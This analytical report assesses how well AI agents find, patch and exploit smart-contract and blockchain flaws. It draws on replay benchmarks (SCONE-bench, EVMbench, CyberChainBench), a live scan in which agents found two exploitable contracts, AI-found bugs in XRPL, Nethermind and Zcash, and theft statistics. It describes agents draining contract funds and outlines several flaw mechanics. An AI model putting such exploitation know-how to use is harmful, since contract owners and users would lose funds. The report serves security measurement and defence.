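However, the models might have read about many of these thefts in their training text. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at 34 thefts that happened after the models' training cutoffs, the dates when that text ends. Three models together reproduced 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a later cutoff than the others, reproduced 13 of the 20 thefts that came after its cutoff, worth $3.7 million. A year earlier, agents had reproduced 2% of the later thefts, worth about $5,000.

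The agents exploited a similar share of contracts in the two groups, 51% of the whole collection and 56% of the later thefts. But the average success brought in about $2.7 million in the whole collection and only about $240,000 in the later group. The difference came from how much money the targeted contracts held at the time. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful relation between the amount taken and any of their measures of complexity, such as how complicated the code was or how long the flaw had gone unused. These results cover only contracts that somebody robbed, so they can't rule out that the richest contracts that haven't been robbed are harder to rob.

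Two thefts, from FPC and WebKeyDAO, account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 successes were worth about $370,000 together. GPT-5 took $1.12 million by exploiting the FPC flaw, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it went after far more of the assets that the flaw exposed. A count of successes would treat these two attacks as equal.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) updated the test with 12 thefts that came to light after 1 January 2026, the latest cutoff of any model tested. Each model again had eight tries. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at such work, produced working exploits for all 12 and took $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

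Xiao and colleagues found that the takings doubled about every 1.3 months over 2025. The update by Cheng and colleagues puts the doubling time at 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5. These rates deserve less weight than the counts. Only two models could exploit the Truebit contract, and only Mythos Preview could exploit the Makina contract within eight tries. When a few rich contracts make up most of the total, exploiting one more of them adds millions to a model's takings, far more than exploiting several poor ones. The newer doubling time therefore depends heavily on which contracts thieves happened to rob that winter.

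On thefts that the models could not have read about, the share of contracts that agents exploited rose from 2% to 56% to 100% in roughly a year and a half, though each percentage comes from a different and fairly small group of cases. The 12-case version can measure little further improvement, since a model that exploits every contract can improve only by taking more from each.

All the models in the update are Anthropic's own, but the research group Epoch AI, which compiles its own index of cyber abilities, also found a large jump with Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Stronger models have appeared since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in browser software. Agents built on current models are probably better at robbing contracts than any of the replay results so far suggest.

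### Finding, fixing and exploiting compared

A test that measures only attacks cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, because defenders need to find and fix flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, which tests agents on finding, fixing and exploiting flaws. Most of its flaws come from Code4rena, a site where outside auditors compete to find errors in a project's code. EVMbench resembles a replay test but is not one, because many of these flaws never led to a theft and the agent works on a fresh local blockchain instead of a copy of a real one.

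In EVMbench's *detect* mode, an agent reads a project's code and writes a report, which another AI model checks against the flaws that human auditors found. In *patch* mode, the agent edits the code and passes if the known attack fails and the program's ordinary functions still work. In *exploit* mode, it must drain the contract's money. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists the best results at launch: Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.6% of 120 flaws, and GPT-5.3-Codex patched 41.5% of 45 and exploited 72.2% of 24. Yukseloglu, a Paradigm partner who worked on the test, writes in *EVMbench* (2026) that the best models could exploit fewer than 20% when the project began.

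OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives slightly different numbers. The collection has 117 flaws instead of 120, and GPT-5.3-Codex's exploit score is 71.0%. OpenAI offers no reason on the page, but the arithmetic suggests one. At launch the older GPT-5 scored 31.9%, as The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark* reported, and its score has since *risen* to 33.3%. Agents can earn part of a point for draining part of the money, so the original scores correspond to about 17.33 and 7.67 points out of 24. If OpenAI removed one flaw that GPT-5.3-Codex had fully exploited and GPT-5 had not, the new scores would be

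16.33 / 23 = 71.0% and 7.67 / 23 = 33.3%

which is exactly what the page now shows. It looks as though OpenAI withdrew three faulty entries, one of them from the exploit task, and recalculated the scores without running the models again.

The most likely cause is a review by the security company OpenZeppelin (2026), which examined part of the collection in early March, when it still had 120 entries. OpenZeppelin found that at least four flaws labeled "high severity" were not real. In one, the supposed attack relied on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping around to a huge number, but the version of the programming language in use stops the transaction when that happens. In another, an attacker was supposed to collect the same refund twice, but the contract erases the order after the first refund. An agent that correctly found nothing wrong with this code would have lost points. OpenZeppelin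 is preparing its own AI tools and so has an interest in the subject, but it published its reasoning for each objection, which anyone can check against the code.

Removing a few bad entries makes little difference to the results. The small size of the exploit task matters more, because each of its 24 flaws counts for about four percentage points. If the 24 are a random sample of similar flaws, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

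EVMbench's exploit score is far higher than its other two scores, but this does not show that AI is better at attacking than at defending. The scores are not comparable because each comes from a different selection of flaws, and the tasks also differ in how much they require. OpenAI notes that agents in detect mode sometimes stop after finding a single flaw, which lowers their score but would not hinder a thief.

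When agents got hints about where the flaw was, their success rate rose from 63% to 96% for exploiting it and from 39% to 94% for patching it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. If those figures are right, finding the flaw is the hard part of both tasks.

CyberChainBench suggests that patching a flaw can be difficult even after it has been found. Huang and colleagues collected 541 past thefts on nine blockchains and tested agents on copies of the real networks. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching. Patching was its lowest score even though agents received the flaw's location and type and a record of the original attack for that task.

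The likely reason is that the test was harder. A patch had to stop the original theft and also leave a set of genuine past transactions working as before. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the thefts, but only 1.1% of its patches passed both checks, because most of them blocked all users along with the thief. GPT-5.5 stopped only 47.9% of the thefts, but its patches passed both checks far more often. A patch that blocks everyone might still serve as a pause in an emergency.

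The patch task covers only 94 of the 541 cases. Of the robbed contracts, 153 used an upgradeable proxy, and Huang and colleagues dropped those with missing source code or past transactions. In the other 388 cases, or 72% of the total, there was no proxy through which anyone could have installed a patch. The exploit task has no such restriction, because an attacker does not need the contract to be upgradeable. Comparing the 43.7% for exploitation with the 23.4% for patching therefore makes the defenders' position look better than it was, since most of the robbed contracts could not be patched.

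### Skill or memory

A model that has read an account of a theft may reproduce the attack without being able to find a new one. This is a risk for SCONE-bench, CyberChainBench and the a16z test, which all draw on DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of past thefts with working code for each attack. EVMbench has a similar problem. OpenZeppelin observed that most of the flaws in the benchmark's tasks come from public audit reports from 2024 and 2025, and that the best models at its launch had training cutoffs between May and August 2025. Cutting off the agent's internet access during the test stops it from looking up the answer but not from recalling it from training.

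In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tried to measure how much this matters. In late February and early March they repeated the detect task with 26 combinations of model and surrounding software. They then added 22 thefts from after mid-February, too recent to be in any of the models' training data. Opus 4.6 detected 47.5% of the EVMbench flaws and 65% of the flaws behind the new thefts that they could grade.

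Seven of the eight combinations tested on both collections did better on the new thefts. If the earlier scores had come mainly from memory, they would probably have done worse. The comparison is imperfect, because each new theft had a single flaw to find while the audits often had several, and a flaw already used in a theft may be easier to recognize than one an auditor wrote up. Still, the agents probably could not have memorized the answers for the new thefts, because those answers did not exist when the models were trained.

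Huang and colleagues found signs of memory in their own collection when they compared 455 older thefts with 86 from 2025 or later. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% on the older thefts to 20.9% on the newer ones, while its exploit score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that having read about a theft helps a model more in naming the flaw than in writing a working attack. However, Opus 4.7 may have read about some of the 2025 thefts, which would make the true effect of memory larger than these figures suggest. Huang and colleagues treat 2025 as later than every model's cutoff, whereas Cheng and colleagues, who also tested Opus 4.7, counted only thefts reported from January 2026 onward as safely after its cutoff.

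Memorization probably inflates some of the older scores, especially for detection, but it cannot explain how Mythos Preview reproduced all 12 of the 2026 thefts it was tested on.

### Why similar agents get such different scores

The main contrary evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who gave five agents up to six hours on each of the 22 new thefts. None of the 110 attempts produced a profit. The team concluded that writing a working attack is much harder on real contracts than EVMbench implies, and that finding the flaw is not the main obstacle. Other teams had tested models from the same few months on real thefts and gotten very different results.

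| Test | Past thefts | Information the agent began with | Best exploit result for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou | 36 | Contract address | 23 of 36 in two runs (o3-pro) |
| Xiao and colleagues | 20 after cutoff | Contract code and balances | 13 of 20 in eight tries (Opus 4.5) |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 after cutoff | Contract and copied network, no hints | 0 of 22 (five models) |
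| Park and Gleason | 20 | Contract address | 2 of 20 (GPT-5.4) |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 after cutoff | As in Xiao and colleagues' test | 12 of 12 in eight tries (Mythos Preview) |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 | Type and location of the flaw | 43.7% of the thieves' profit, on average (GPT-5.5) |

Differences between models can't explain this spread. Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts in Xiao and colleagues' 2025 test, while its successor, Opus 4.6, exploited none in Peng and colleagues' test a few months later. The two tests placed different demands on the agent. Xiao and colleagues provided the code, the relevant balances and a large sum to attack with. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the state of the network and obtain the tokens they needed. Many spent most of their time reading, or gave up after a few failed transactions.

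The number of tries matters as well. If an agent has a 20% chance of exploiting a contract in a single run, and its runs are independent, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds is

1 − 0.8^8 = 83%

Eight tries is close to what a real attacker would have, because failed attempts on a private copy of the system use only computing time and nobody sees them. A single-run score is a better measure of how well an agent reasons than of what a patient thief could do with it.

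The software around the model may matter most. In Gervais and Zhou's system, o3 succeeded in 43% of its runs. *EvoPoC* (2026) describes a system that gives a model organized knowledge about how such attacks work, and reports a success rate of 89.8% with o3 and more than 78% with every model tested. It used a different selection of past thefts, so the comparison is only suggestive. Park and Gleason tested their agent on one set of thefts, with and without structured knowledge drawn from real attacks, and the knowledge raised its success rate from 10% to 70%, according to Coinlive. They meant the 70% as an upper limit, and the agent still had trouble with attacks that needed several contracts in sequence and sometimes misjudged whether an attack would be profitable.

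Similar gaps appear in detection. The security company Cecuro tested two agents running the same model on 90 contracts that thieves had exploited since October 2024. Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a plain coding agent detected the flaw in 34% of them and Cecuro's specialized agent in 92%. Cecuro sells security services, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the company has not released the specialized agent. Peng and colleagues, who had no product to compare, found that changing the software around the model moved detection scores by five points at most. But they only swapped one general-purpose coding program for another, without adding specialist knowledge.

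A score of zero from an off-the-shelf agent is therefore poor evidence that a contract is safe from someone who has spent months adapting an agent. Specialists, whether attackers or defenders, can probably get much better results from a given model than the published averages suggest. Ordinary developers can get results closer to the averages, and the developers of a small contract are less likely to be specialists than the people trying to rob it.

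### What the copies leave out

Nobody else is active on a copied blockchain. On the real Ethereum, an agent that sends its attack through the mempool risks being front-run, and other thieves may be working on the same contract. An attack that succeeds on the copy might therefore earn the attacker nothing on the real chain, although the owners would lose their money either way. EVMbench also leaves out anything that depends on exact timing, and nearly all the thefts in CyberChainBench took place within a single transaction. Slower attacks, such as gathering enough votes to take over a project's governance, are missing.

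The copies also have no defenders to pause the contract, withdraw a deposit or notice an odd transaction. This may be realistic for a theft that takes one transaction, because defenders have no time to react, though they may have had time to act beforehand. For 19 thefts, Gervais and Zhou worked out how long the flaw had been open before the thief used it, then estimated how often A1 would have produced a working exploit first. With o3-pro, the estimate was 46.5% if the search began as soon as the flaw appeared, 27.0% if a day later and 21.0% if a week later. (Their abstract gives a much steeper drop, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the first range doesn't account for the chance that the agent finds nothing.) These estimates assume that only defenders have A1. Thieves who also had it would leave them less time.

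Most of the agents also had more money than a thief would. A million ether is worth billions of dollars. Real attackers often use flash loans, which let them borrow a large sum without collateral as long as they repay it within the same transaction, but they can borrow only what lenders have available. Gervais and Zhou gave their agents large reserves so the agents would not have to arrange such loans. Some attacks that pass the test would therefore be harder to carry out in practice, though the real thieves in these collections all succeeded with the money they could find.

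Dollar totals are the least reliable of the published figures, even where the attacks are realistic. The median theft in CyberChainBench brought in $49,000, but a few enormous thefts raise the mean to $2.1 million. Huang and colleagues therefore score each attack as a share of what the real thief took, up to 100%, so that every theft counts equally. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same, at 43.7% and 43.3%, yet GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million and GPT-5.4 only $25.3 million. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, scored 36.6% and took $44.7 million. Ranking the three by money would put DeepSeek V4 Pro far ahead of GPT-5.4, although it scored lower when every theft counted equally.

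Every contract in a replay test has a flaw that someone has already exploited, which is the most important difference from real life. This can make the agents look worse than they are, since they get no credit for finding flaws that people have missed. It also makes searching for flaws look far more productive than it is. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use SCONE-bench to work out an attacker's profit, because someone had already picked out the vulnerable contracts.

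Real attackers and defenders have to search contracts that are mostly sound. The lowest rate of exploitable flaws that Gervais and Zhou considered in their economic model was one contract in a thousand. At that rate, an agent that exploits 65% of flawed contracts, as Opus 4.5 did, would have to examine about 1,540 contracts for each success. When Xiao and colleagues ran their agents on 2,849 live contracts with no known flaws, the agents found two they could exploit.

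## AI searches of live contracts

An agent that gets nothing in a replay test has missed a flaw that a thief once used. Contracts that nobody has robbed offer no known flaw to check against, so a clean result could mean that the contract has no flaws or that the agent missed them, and someone has to check every flaw the agent reports. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) compares the output of Heimdallr, an AI auditing system, with the published results of human auditing contests. When Heimdallr reported a flaw that no contestant had, the researchers had to examine it by hand, because Heimdallr might have been wrong or the contestants might have missed a real flaw.

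Searching live contracts is also more informative, because an agent cannot have memorized a flaw that nobody has published. False alarms matter here, since most of the contracts are sound. Peng and colleagues note that both EVMbench and their own test reward agents for finding real flaws but don't penalize false reports. An agent that reports 20 flaws, of which 3 are real, "creates more work than it saves".

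### The October 2025 scan

On 3 October 2025, Xiao and colleagues had two agents, one running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other GPT-5, search 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. Developers had deployed them all in the previous six months on Binance Smart Chain, an Ethereum-compatible network. The agents worked only on private copies, and each had one try per contract instead of the eight allowed in the replay test.

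Both agents found the same two zero-days. One was in a token contract that gave holders a share of every transaction. Its developers forgot to make the function for estimating these payments read-only, so anyone who asked for an estimate also received extra tokens. An attacker could have sold them for about $2,500. The other was in a contract that let people launch their own tokens and collected trading fees on their behalf. If a token's creator had not named anyone to receive the fees, a stranger could claim them.

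The two attacks were worth $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each on average, so the average profit per exploit was

(3,694 − 3,476) / 2 = $109

Xiao and colleagues are right to conclude that profitable theft by an autonomous agent is technically feasible, but the profit was only 6% of the cost, not counting pay for anyone who built and ran the agent. If the agent had missed either flaw, it would have lost money. The researchers calculated costs for GPT-5 because it was the cheaper model. Sonnet 4.5 found the same flaws, but would have lost money if its runs had cost even 7% more than GPT-5's.

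The amount an attack could steal also depended on timing. In June, when traders had more money in the first token, the same attack could have brought in nearly $19,000, enough to pay for the whole scan five times.

Two finds are too few to estimate precisely how common such flaws are. The observed rate is one contract in about 1,425, but if these contracts are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one in 400 to one in 12,000. At $1.22 a contract, each find would cost an attacker between just under $500 and more than $14,000 across that range. Another scan of the same size could therefore have made a good profit or lost nearly all the money spent on it.

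Nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by making two separate catches, multiplying their sizes and dividing by the number of animals that turn up in both. Applied to the two agents, the formula gives

2 × 2 / 2 = 2

flaws in total, which would mean that the agents found everything. But the formula assumes that the two searches are independent, and two AI models probably overlook many of the same difficult flaws.

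Newer models would probably find more. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview could reproduce every theft in the updated replay test. Searching has also become cheaper. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for a typical successful exploit fell by about two-thirds (Xiao and colleagues give both 70.2% and 65.8%). The saving on a scan may be smaller, because most of the money goes to checking contracts in which the agent finds nothing.

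It is harder to say how agents would do against contracts that hold hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI cautions that heavily used contracts get much more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit. The scan is not evidence either way, since both flawed contracts held little money.

### Nobody to tell

Xiao and colleagues tried to report both flaws. The first contract's developers did not answer, so the team began arranging a rescue with SEAL, a group of white hats. Before they finished, an unconnected, anonymous white hat returned the assets to their owners. The team found no way to contact the second contract's developer. Four days after the agents found that contract's flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000 in fees.

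Private disclosure, the usual practice in computer security, requires a recipient. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) notes that contract owners may be pseudonymous and often have no channel for receiving reports. A finder who cannot reach the owner can keep quiet, publish a warning that thieves can also read, or take the money for safekeeping and risk having its owners or the courts treat this as theft. Even an upgradeable contract is unpatchable in practice if nobody can reach the person who holds the admin key.

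Keeping quiet about the flaw in the second contract did not protect it. Other people exploited both flaws soon after the agents found them, apparently independently. In the RAND study of secret flaws, by contrast, outsiders had found only 5.7% after a year. Two cases can't establish a rediscovery rate, and these were simple mistakes in public code that controlled money, where one would expect rediscovery to be fastest. But cheap scans find this kind of flaw.

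### Flaws in the networks' own software

AI tools have also found serious flaws in the software that runs blockchains. This software usually has maintainers who answer messages, and the results have been much better.

The XRP Ledger, a payment network developed largely by the company Ripple, changes its rules through amendments, which take effect only if enough validators vote for them. In February 2026 validators were voting on Batch, an amendment that would let users bundle several transactions. On 19 February the researcher Pranamya Keshkamat and Apex, an AI tool made by the security company Cantina, reported an error in how Batch checked signatures. According to XRPL Labs' *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (2026), an attacker could have used the error to make payments from other people's accounts without their keys.

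Ripple's engineers reproduced the attack the same day and advised validators to vote no. Four days later, an emergency release blocked the Batch amendment. No funds had been at risk, because Batch was not yet active and its developers were already holding it back until a related amendment was in place. The repair took longer. Ripple hired the security company Halborn (2026) to review the corrected code in March and April, and Halborn found nothing serious. In August, ThreatCluster's *XRP Ledger Revives Vulnerable Features Amid Security Concerns* (2026) reported that Batch was due to return in the next version.

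AI tools have also found flaws in code that was already running. Also in February, the security company Octane announced that its AI tool had found a flaw in Nethermind, one of the programs that Ethereum's node operators use. An attacker could have used the flaw to make validators miss their turns to add a block. DL News' *AI-powered audit uncovers ‘high-severity’ bug in Ethereum software* reported that it could have affected nearly 40% of Ethereum's validators. The news site ForkLog reported that developers had fixed the flaw, that an investigation found no past attacks, and that the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, paid Octane $50,000. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Foundation's own security team used AI agents to find and fix a flaw that let a remote attacker crash part of the software Ethereum nodes use to exchange messages.

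Zcash is a cryptocurrency that lets people hide their payments. Its newest private pool, Orchard, relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden transaction obeys the rules without revealing its contents. On 29 May 2026 Taylor Hornby, a security researcher working for the development group Shielded Labs, found that Orchard would accept certain false proofs. He was using Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released the day before. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that he wrote a working exploit with the model's help and ran it on a private test network, where it created unlimited, undetectable counterfeit coins.

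The flaw had existed since Orchard opened in May 2022, even though many of the world's best cryptographers had studied the system. Wilcox and colleagues argue that this makes an earlier attack unlikely, though cryptography alone can't rule one out because of Orchard's privacy. Their argument is fairly convincing for the years before AI could do such work, but weaker for the spring of 2026, when attackers had capable models too. Hornby had been examining Zcash with AI since April and found the flaw only with the newest model. This suggests that older models might have missed it, although he may not have looked closely at that part of the code before.

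The security company zkSecurity says advanced cryptography is losing an "accidental shelter" that existed because few people understood the code and attackers found easier targets elsewhere. The company counts two exploits of live zero-knowledge systems in 2026, the first on record. In one, white hats rescued about $1.5 million, and the other was a theft.

Repairing Zcash took four days and required a hard fork. According to the developers' account, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, engineers confirmed the flaw within hours but did not release a direct patch, because anyone reading the new code could have worked out the flaw. They first asked miners, who add the blocks on Zcash, to install a change that suspended Orchard, without revealing why. The first attempt failed, and a second succeeded about two hours behind schedule. About a day later, just after midnight on 3 June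 in New York, the hard fork corrected the flaw and reopened Orchard.

The developers found no evidence of theft. Zcash counts the coins entering and leaving each pool, so counterfeiters could not have pushed the total supply above its limit. They could still have withdrawn coins that belonged to other Orchard users.

Parity's customers asked for a hard fork for years without getting one, while Zcash's developers got theirs in days. This was presumably because the Zcash flaw threatened everyone who held the currency, and nobody had to decide whose losses justified a fork. The owners of one small contract are unlikely to get a hard fork to protect it.

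### Thousands of reports at once

In August 2026, after thieves stole more than $100 million in bitcoin through a flaw in Coldcard hardware wallets, a developer group called the Bitcoin Red Team began using AI to search the open-source software around Bitcoin. OpenSats, a nonprofit that funds such software, paid for the AI, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Red Team Finds 85 Critical Flaws Across 390 Open Source Repos*. In *Bitcoin Red Team Update*, one of the group's leaders, a software engineer who goes by calle, reported 7,958 findings in 501 projects after 108 hours. Of those findings, 1,280 were rated high or critical. The AI had cost more than $58,000 by then, or about $116 per project, not counting the time of 25 developers.

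Nobody outside the group had confirmed most of these findings. Only 24.7%, or just under 2,000, came with a reproducible demonstration, and the group had so far reported 29.4% to the affected projects. It had also tightened its severity ratings after maintainers' feedback on earlier ones.

Core Lightning is software for a network that handles small, fast bitcoin payments. On 27 August its main developer, Blockstream (2026), said that several of the many AI-generated reports it had received that month described real flaws, and the next day it released a corrected version. Blockstream's *Update Now* (2026) thanks the Red Team and calle among 16 reporters, without matching them to particular flaws. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, relayed the developers' statement that they knew of no attacks. Blockstream withheld the new version's source code for two weeks, for much the same reason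 that Zcash's developers had delayed their patch. Operators who could not upgrade at once could disconnect their nodes from other users and still watch the blockchain for cheating.

Checking reports is now most of the work. Baxevanis writes that most of what the Ethereum Foundation's agents report is wrong, duplicated or out of scope. Some crashes happen only in a test version of a program, and some supposed attacks start from a value that no real attacker could produce. On mature, heavily audited code, checking confirms almost none of the reports. The agents also tend to miss flaws that arise when several steps, each valid, happen in the wrong order.

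Thieves need much less of this checking because they can discard every attempt that doesn't pay. A maintainer has to read reports about crashes, delays and unlikely combinations of events, any of which might be serious. False alarms therefore make more work for defenders than for thieves, at least where a flaw can be exploited directly for money.

An AI review that finds no flaw can also mislead. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) reports that Coinkite, the maker of the Coldcard wallet, had used AI tools to review the wallet's internal software before the theft. The tools missed a flaw in how separate components worked together. The flaw affected the random numbers the devices used to create their owners' private keys, so a software update alone cannot protect existing keys. Bitcoin Magazine warned that owners have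 to create new keys on corrected devices and move their bitcoin to those keys.

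## The record of thefts from 2016 to 2026

If AI has so far helped thieves more than owners, thieves should be robbing more contracts than they used to. This is hard to check, even though thefts on a public blockchain leave a permanent record, because the companies that count thefts disagree about what to include and thieves take most of the money without exploiting a flaw in a contract.

### How the databases count

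The thefts from The DAO in 2016 and from Parity's wallets in 2017 were unusual enough that people in the field still know them by name. By late 2020 there were enough cases for a small sample. *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021), an early academic survey, started with 26 incidents found through web searches for phrases such as "defi hack". It then excluded projects that were not listed on DeFi Pulse, a ranking site, or that had no contracts on a blockchain, which left 20 incidents.

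Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, assembled a much larger collection of 181 incidents on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain between April 2018 and April 2022, with losses of at least $3.24 billion. They took the incidents from three public lists, dropped gambling and gaming applications and cases where they could not identify the attacker, and checked the reported losses against the blockchain where they could. The compilers of the three lists do not explain how they choose incidents, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may therefore share any gaps in those lists.

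Most of the recent counts come from companies with a commercial interest in security. CertiK and Hacken audit contracts, TRM Labs and Chainalysis trace stolen funds, and Immunefi runs bug bounties. Their totals differ partly because they count different crimes. For the first half of 2026, CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) reports losses of $1.316 billion in 344 incidents, while TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) reports $972 million in 207. CertiK includes phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into handing over assets or passwords, but TRM Labs leaves it out. Without the $366 million that CertiK attributes to phishing, its total would be $949 million, within 3% of TRM Labs' figure.

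The number of incidents is much less certain than the amount stolen. For the second quarter of 2026, Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) counts 67 incidents, Kot's *Q2 2026 sets record for crypto hacks with $755M stolen* (2026) reports 83, TRM Labs counts 123, and a tally in EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) has 222. The three available dollar totals for that quarter are much closer, at $764 million, $755 million and about $820 million. Every tally includes the same few very large thefts, which account for most of the money, but the number of incidents depends on how thoroughly its compilers look for small ones.

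The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) attributes to Immunefi a count of $972 million lost across 207 hacks. TRM Labs gives exactly the same figures, so Immunefi and TRM Labs are almost certainly citing a single count rather than two independent ones.

### Losses by year

Zhou and colleagues found that DeFi incidents rose from 3.1 a month in 2020 to 8.5 a month in early 2022. The worst month in their data was August 2021, with losses of nearly $600 million. According to Immunefi figures in The Block, losses from DeFi exploits peaked at $2.62 billion in 2022 and have since fallen by 74%, to $680.3 million, even though attacks have become more common.

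Totals for cryptocurrency as a whole have not fallen in the same way. Hacken's quarterly figures add up to about $2.5 billion for 2024 and $4.0 billion for 2025. More than a third of the 2025 total came from one theft in February, when attackers took about $1.45 billion from the exchange Bybit.

The Bybit theft also distorts comparisons with 2026. By CertiK's count, losses in the first half of 2026 were 46.8% lower than a year earlier. CertiK points out that if Bybit is left out they were about 28% higher, and concludes that security has not improved. But that comparison removes the largest theft from the first half of 2025 and keeps the largest from the first half of 2026, the $291 million taken from KelpDAO. Removing the largest from each half gives

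2,474 − 1,450 = $1,024 million in 2025

1,316 − 291 = $1,025 million in 2026

so the rest of the losses did not change. A decline of 47%, a rise of 28% and no change at all are each a fair description of the same data, which is a good reason not to read much into any of them.

Losses were far higher in the second half of the year. Third-quarter losses were $1.28 billion according to the tally in EconoTimes and $1.18 billion according to a separate estimate. For October, the security company PeckShield counted $6.48 billion, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026), nearly all of it from a single theft at the exchange Binance. In November losses fell to about $268 million, according to both PeckShield and CertiK. These counts add up to roughly $9 billion for the first eleven months of 2026, though the counters use different rules. The Binance theft accounts for about 70% of that total, and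 the exchange lost nearly twice as much in one evening as all the victims in Zhou and colleagues' four years of data.

A yearly total therefore depends mostly on whether someone robbed a very large exchange. Even in the first half of 2026, which had no such theft, a few thefts caused most of the losses. Unchained's *Crypto Lost $1.1 Billion Across 212 Exploits in H1 2026* (2026) reports a count by the security company Blockaid in which four thefts made up 64% of the losses and more than 200 others totaled about $358 million. In TRM Labs' data for the same months, the average hack cost $4.7 million, but the median was only $219,000.

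### Flawed code and stolen keys

A thief who steals an admin key or the password to an exchange's wallet does not need a flaw in any contract. The code works as intended, but the wrong person is using it. An AI that searches contracts for errors would find nothing to report in such a case, and it hardly matters whether the contract can be patched.

In Zhou and colleagues' data, errors in contract code contributed to 42% of incidents and flaws in a project's financial design to 40%. Problems with outside services and operations, including stolen keys, contributed to 30%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can have several causes. Price manipulation was the most common single type, at 15%, and stolen keys made up 12%. The data covers only DeFi, so it leaves out the big exchanges, where stolen keys have done the most damage.

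The counts for 2026 show code flaws behind most of the incidents and, in most of the counts, a small part of the money.

| Count | Thefts through flawed code | Losses from flawed code | Losses from stolen keys and compromised systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK, first half | 204 of 344 | $152 million (11.5%) | $445 million (34%) |
| TRM Labs, first half | 125 of 207 | under 24% | about 76% |
| Hacken, second quarter | 44 of 67 | $88 million (11.5%) | $675 million (88%) |

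CertiK's share for keys looks low beside the others, and CertiK seems to have described the category incorrectly. It puts losses from "wallet compromise" at $445 million and attributes them mainly to the thefts from KelpDAO and from Drift, a trading service. But those two thefts total $576 million, more than the whole category. The totals are consistent only if CertiK counted one of them elsewhere, probably among the 44 incidents, worth $353 million, that were not phishing, wallet compromise or flawed code. Counting that theft as wallet compromise would raise the share for keys and systems to about 56%.

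Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) is the exception. The security company attributes $713 million in losses across 94 incidents to vulnerable contracts, nearly five times CertiK's figure from fewer than half as many incidents. Beosin may have counted the KelpDAO theft as a contract flaw, but excluding it would still leave about $420 million. Beosin also reports $303 million in losses from exploits of tokens and unidentified contracts, which other companies may have missed or classified differently. The 11.5% share that CertiK and Hacken each report is probably more accurate, since it is compatible with TRM Labs' split, but bad code and bad management are hard to separate.

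The Drift and KelpDAO thefts both took place in April 2026, and TRM Labs and Hacken attribute both to North Korea. According to Hacken, the attackers spent about six months cultivating the small group of people whose signatures controlled Drift's contracts, and obtained signed approvals that they could use later. On 1 April they inflated the price of a worthless token they had created, used the approvals, and drained $285 million in about twelve minutes. Drift's controls had no timelock, so nobody had time to cancel the approved change before it took effect.

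KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH that represents deposited ether. To move the token between blockchains, it used a bridge, a service that releases tokens on one chain after checking that someone has given them up on another. A single verifier, run by the bridge's maker, LayerZero, did all the checking. On 18 April, attackers fed that verifier false data, and the bridge released about 116,500 rsETH that no one had given up on another chain. The attackers used these tokens as collateral to borrow ether from Aave, a DeFi lender, which left about $177 million of bad debt.

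Hacken argues that a conventional code audit would not have caught either problem. An AI search limited to the contract code would probably have missed them too, although a human or AI reviewer who looked at KelpDAO's settings could have objected to the single verifier.

The Binance theft had even less to do with contracts. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) reports that North Korean hackers got into an engineer's laptop, installed tools that emptied the company's wallets, and locked out its security team. Binance later said that the attackers had used fake job interviews and an internal AI tool (Cabral, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026). *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (Chainalysis, 2026), which gives a slightly higher total, describes transfers with valid signatures.

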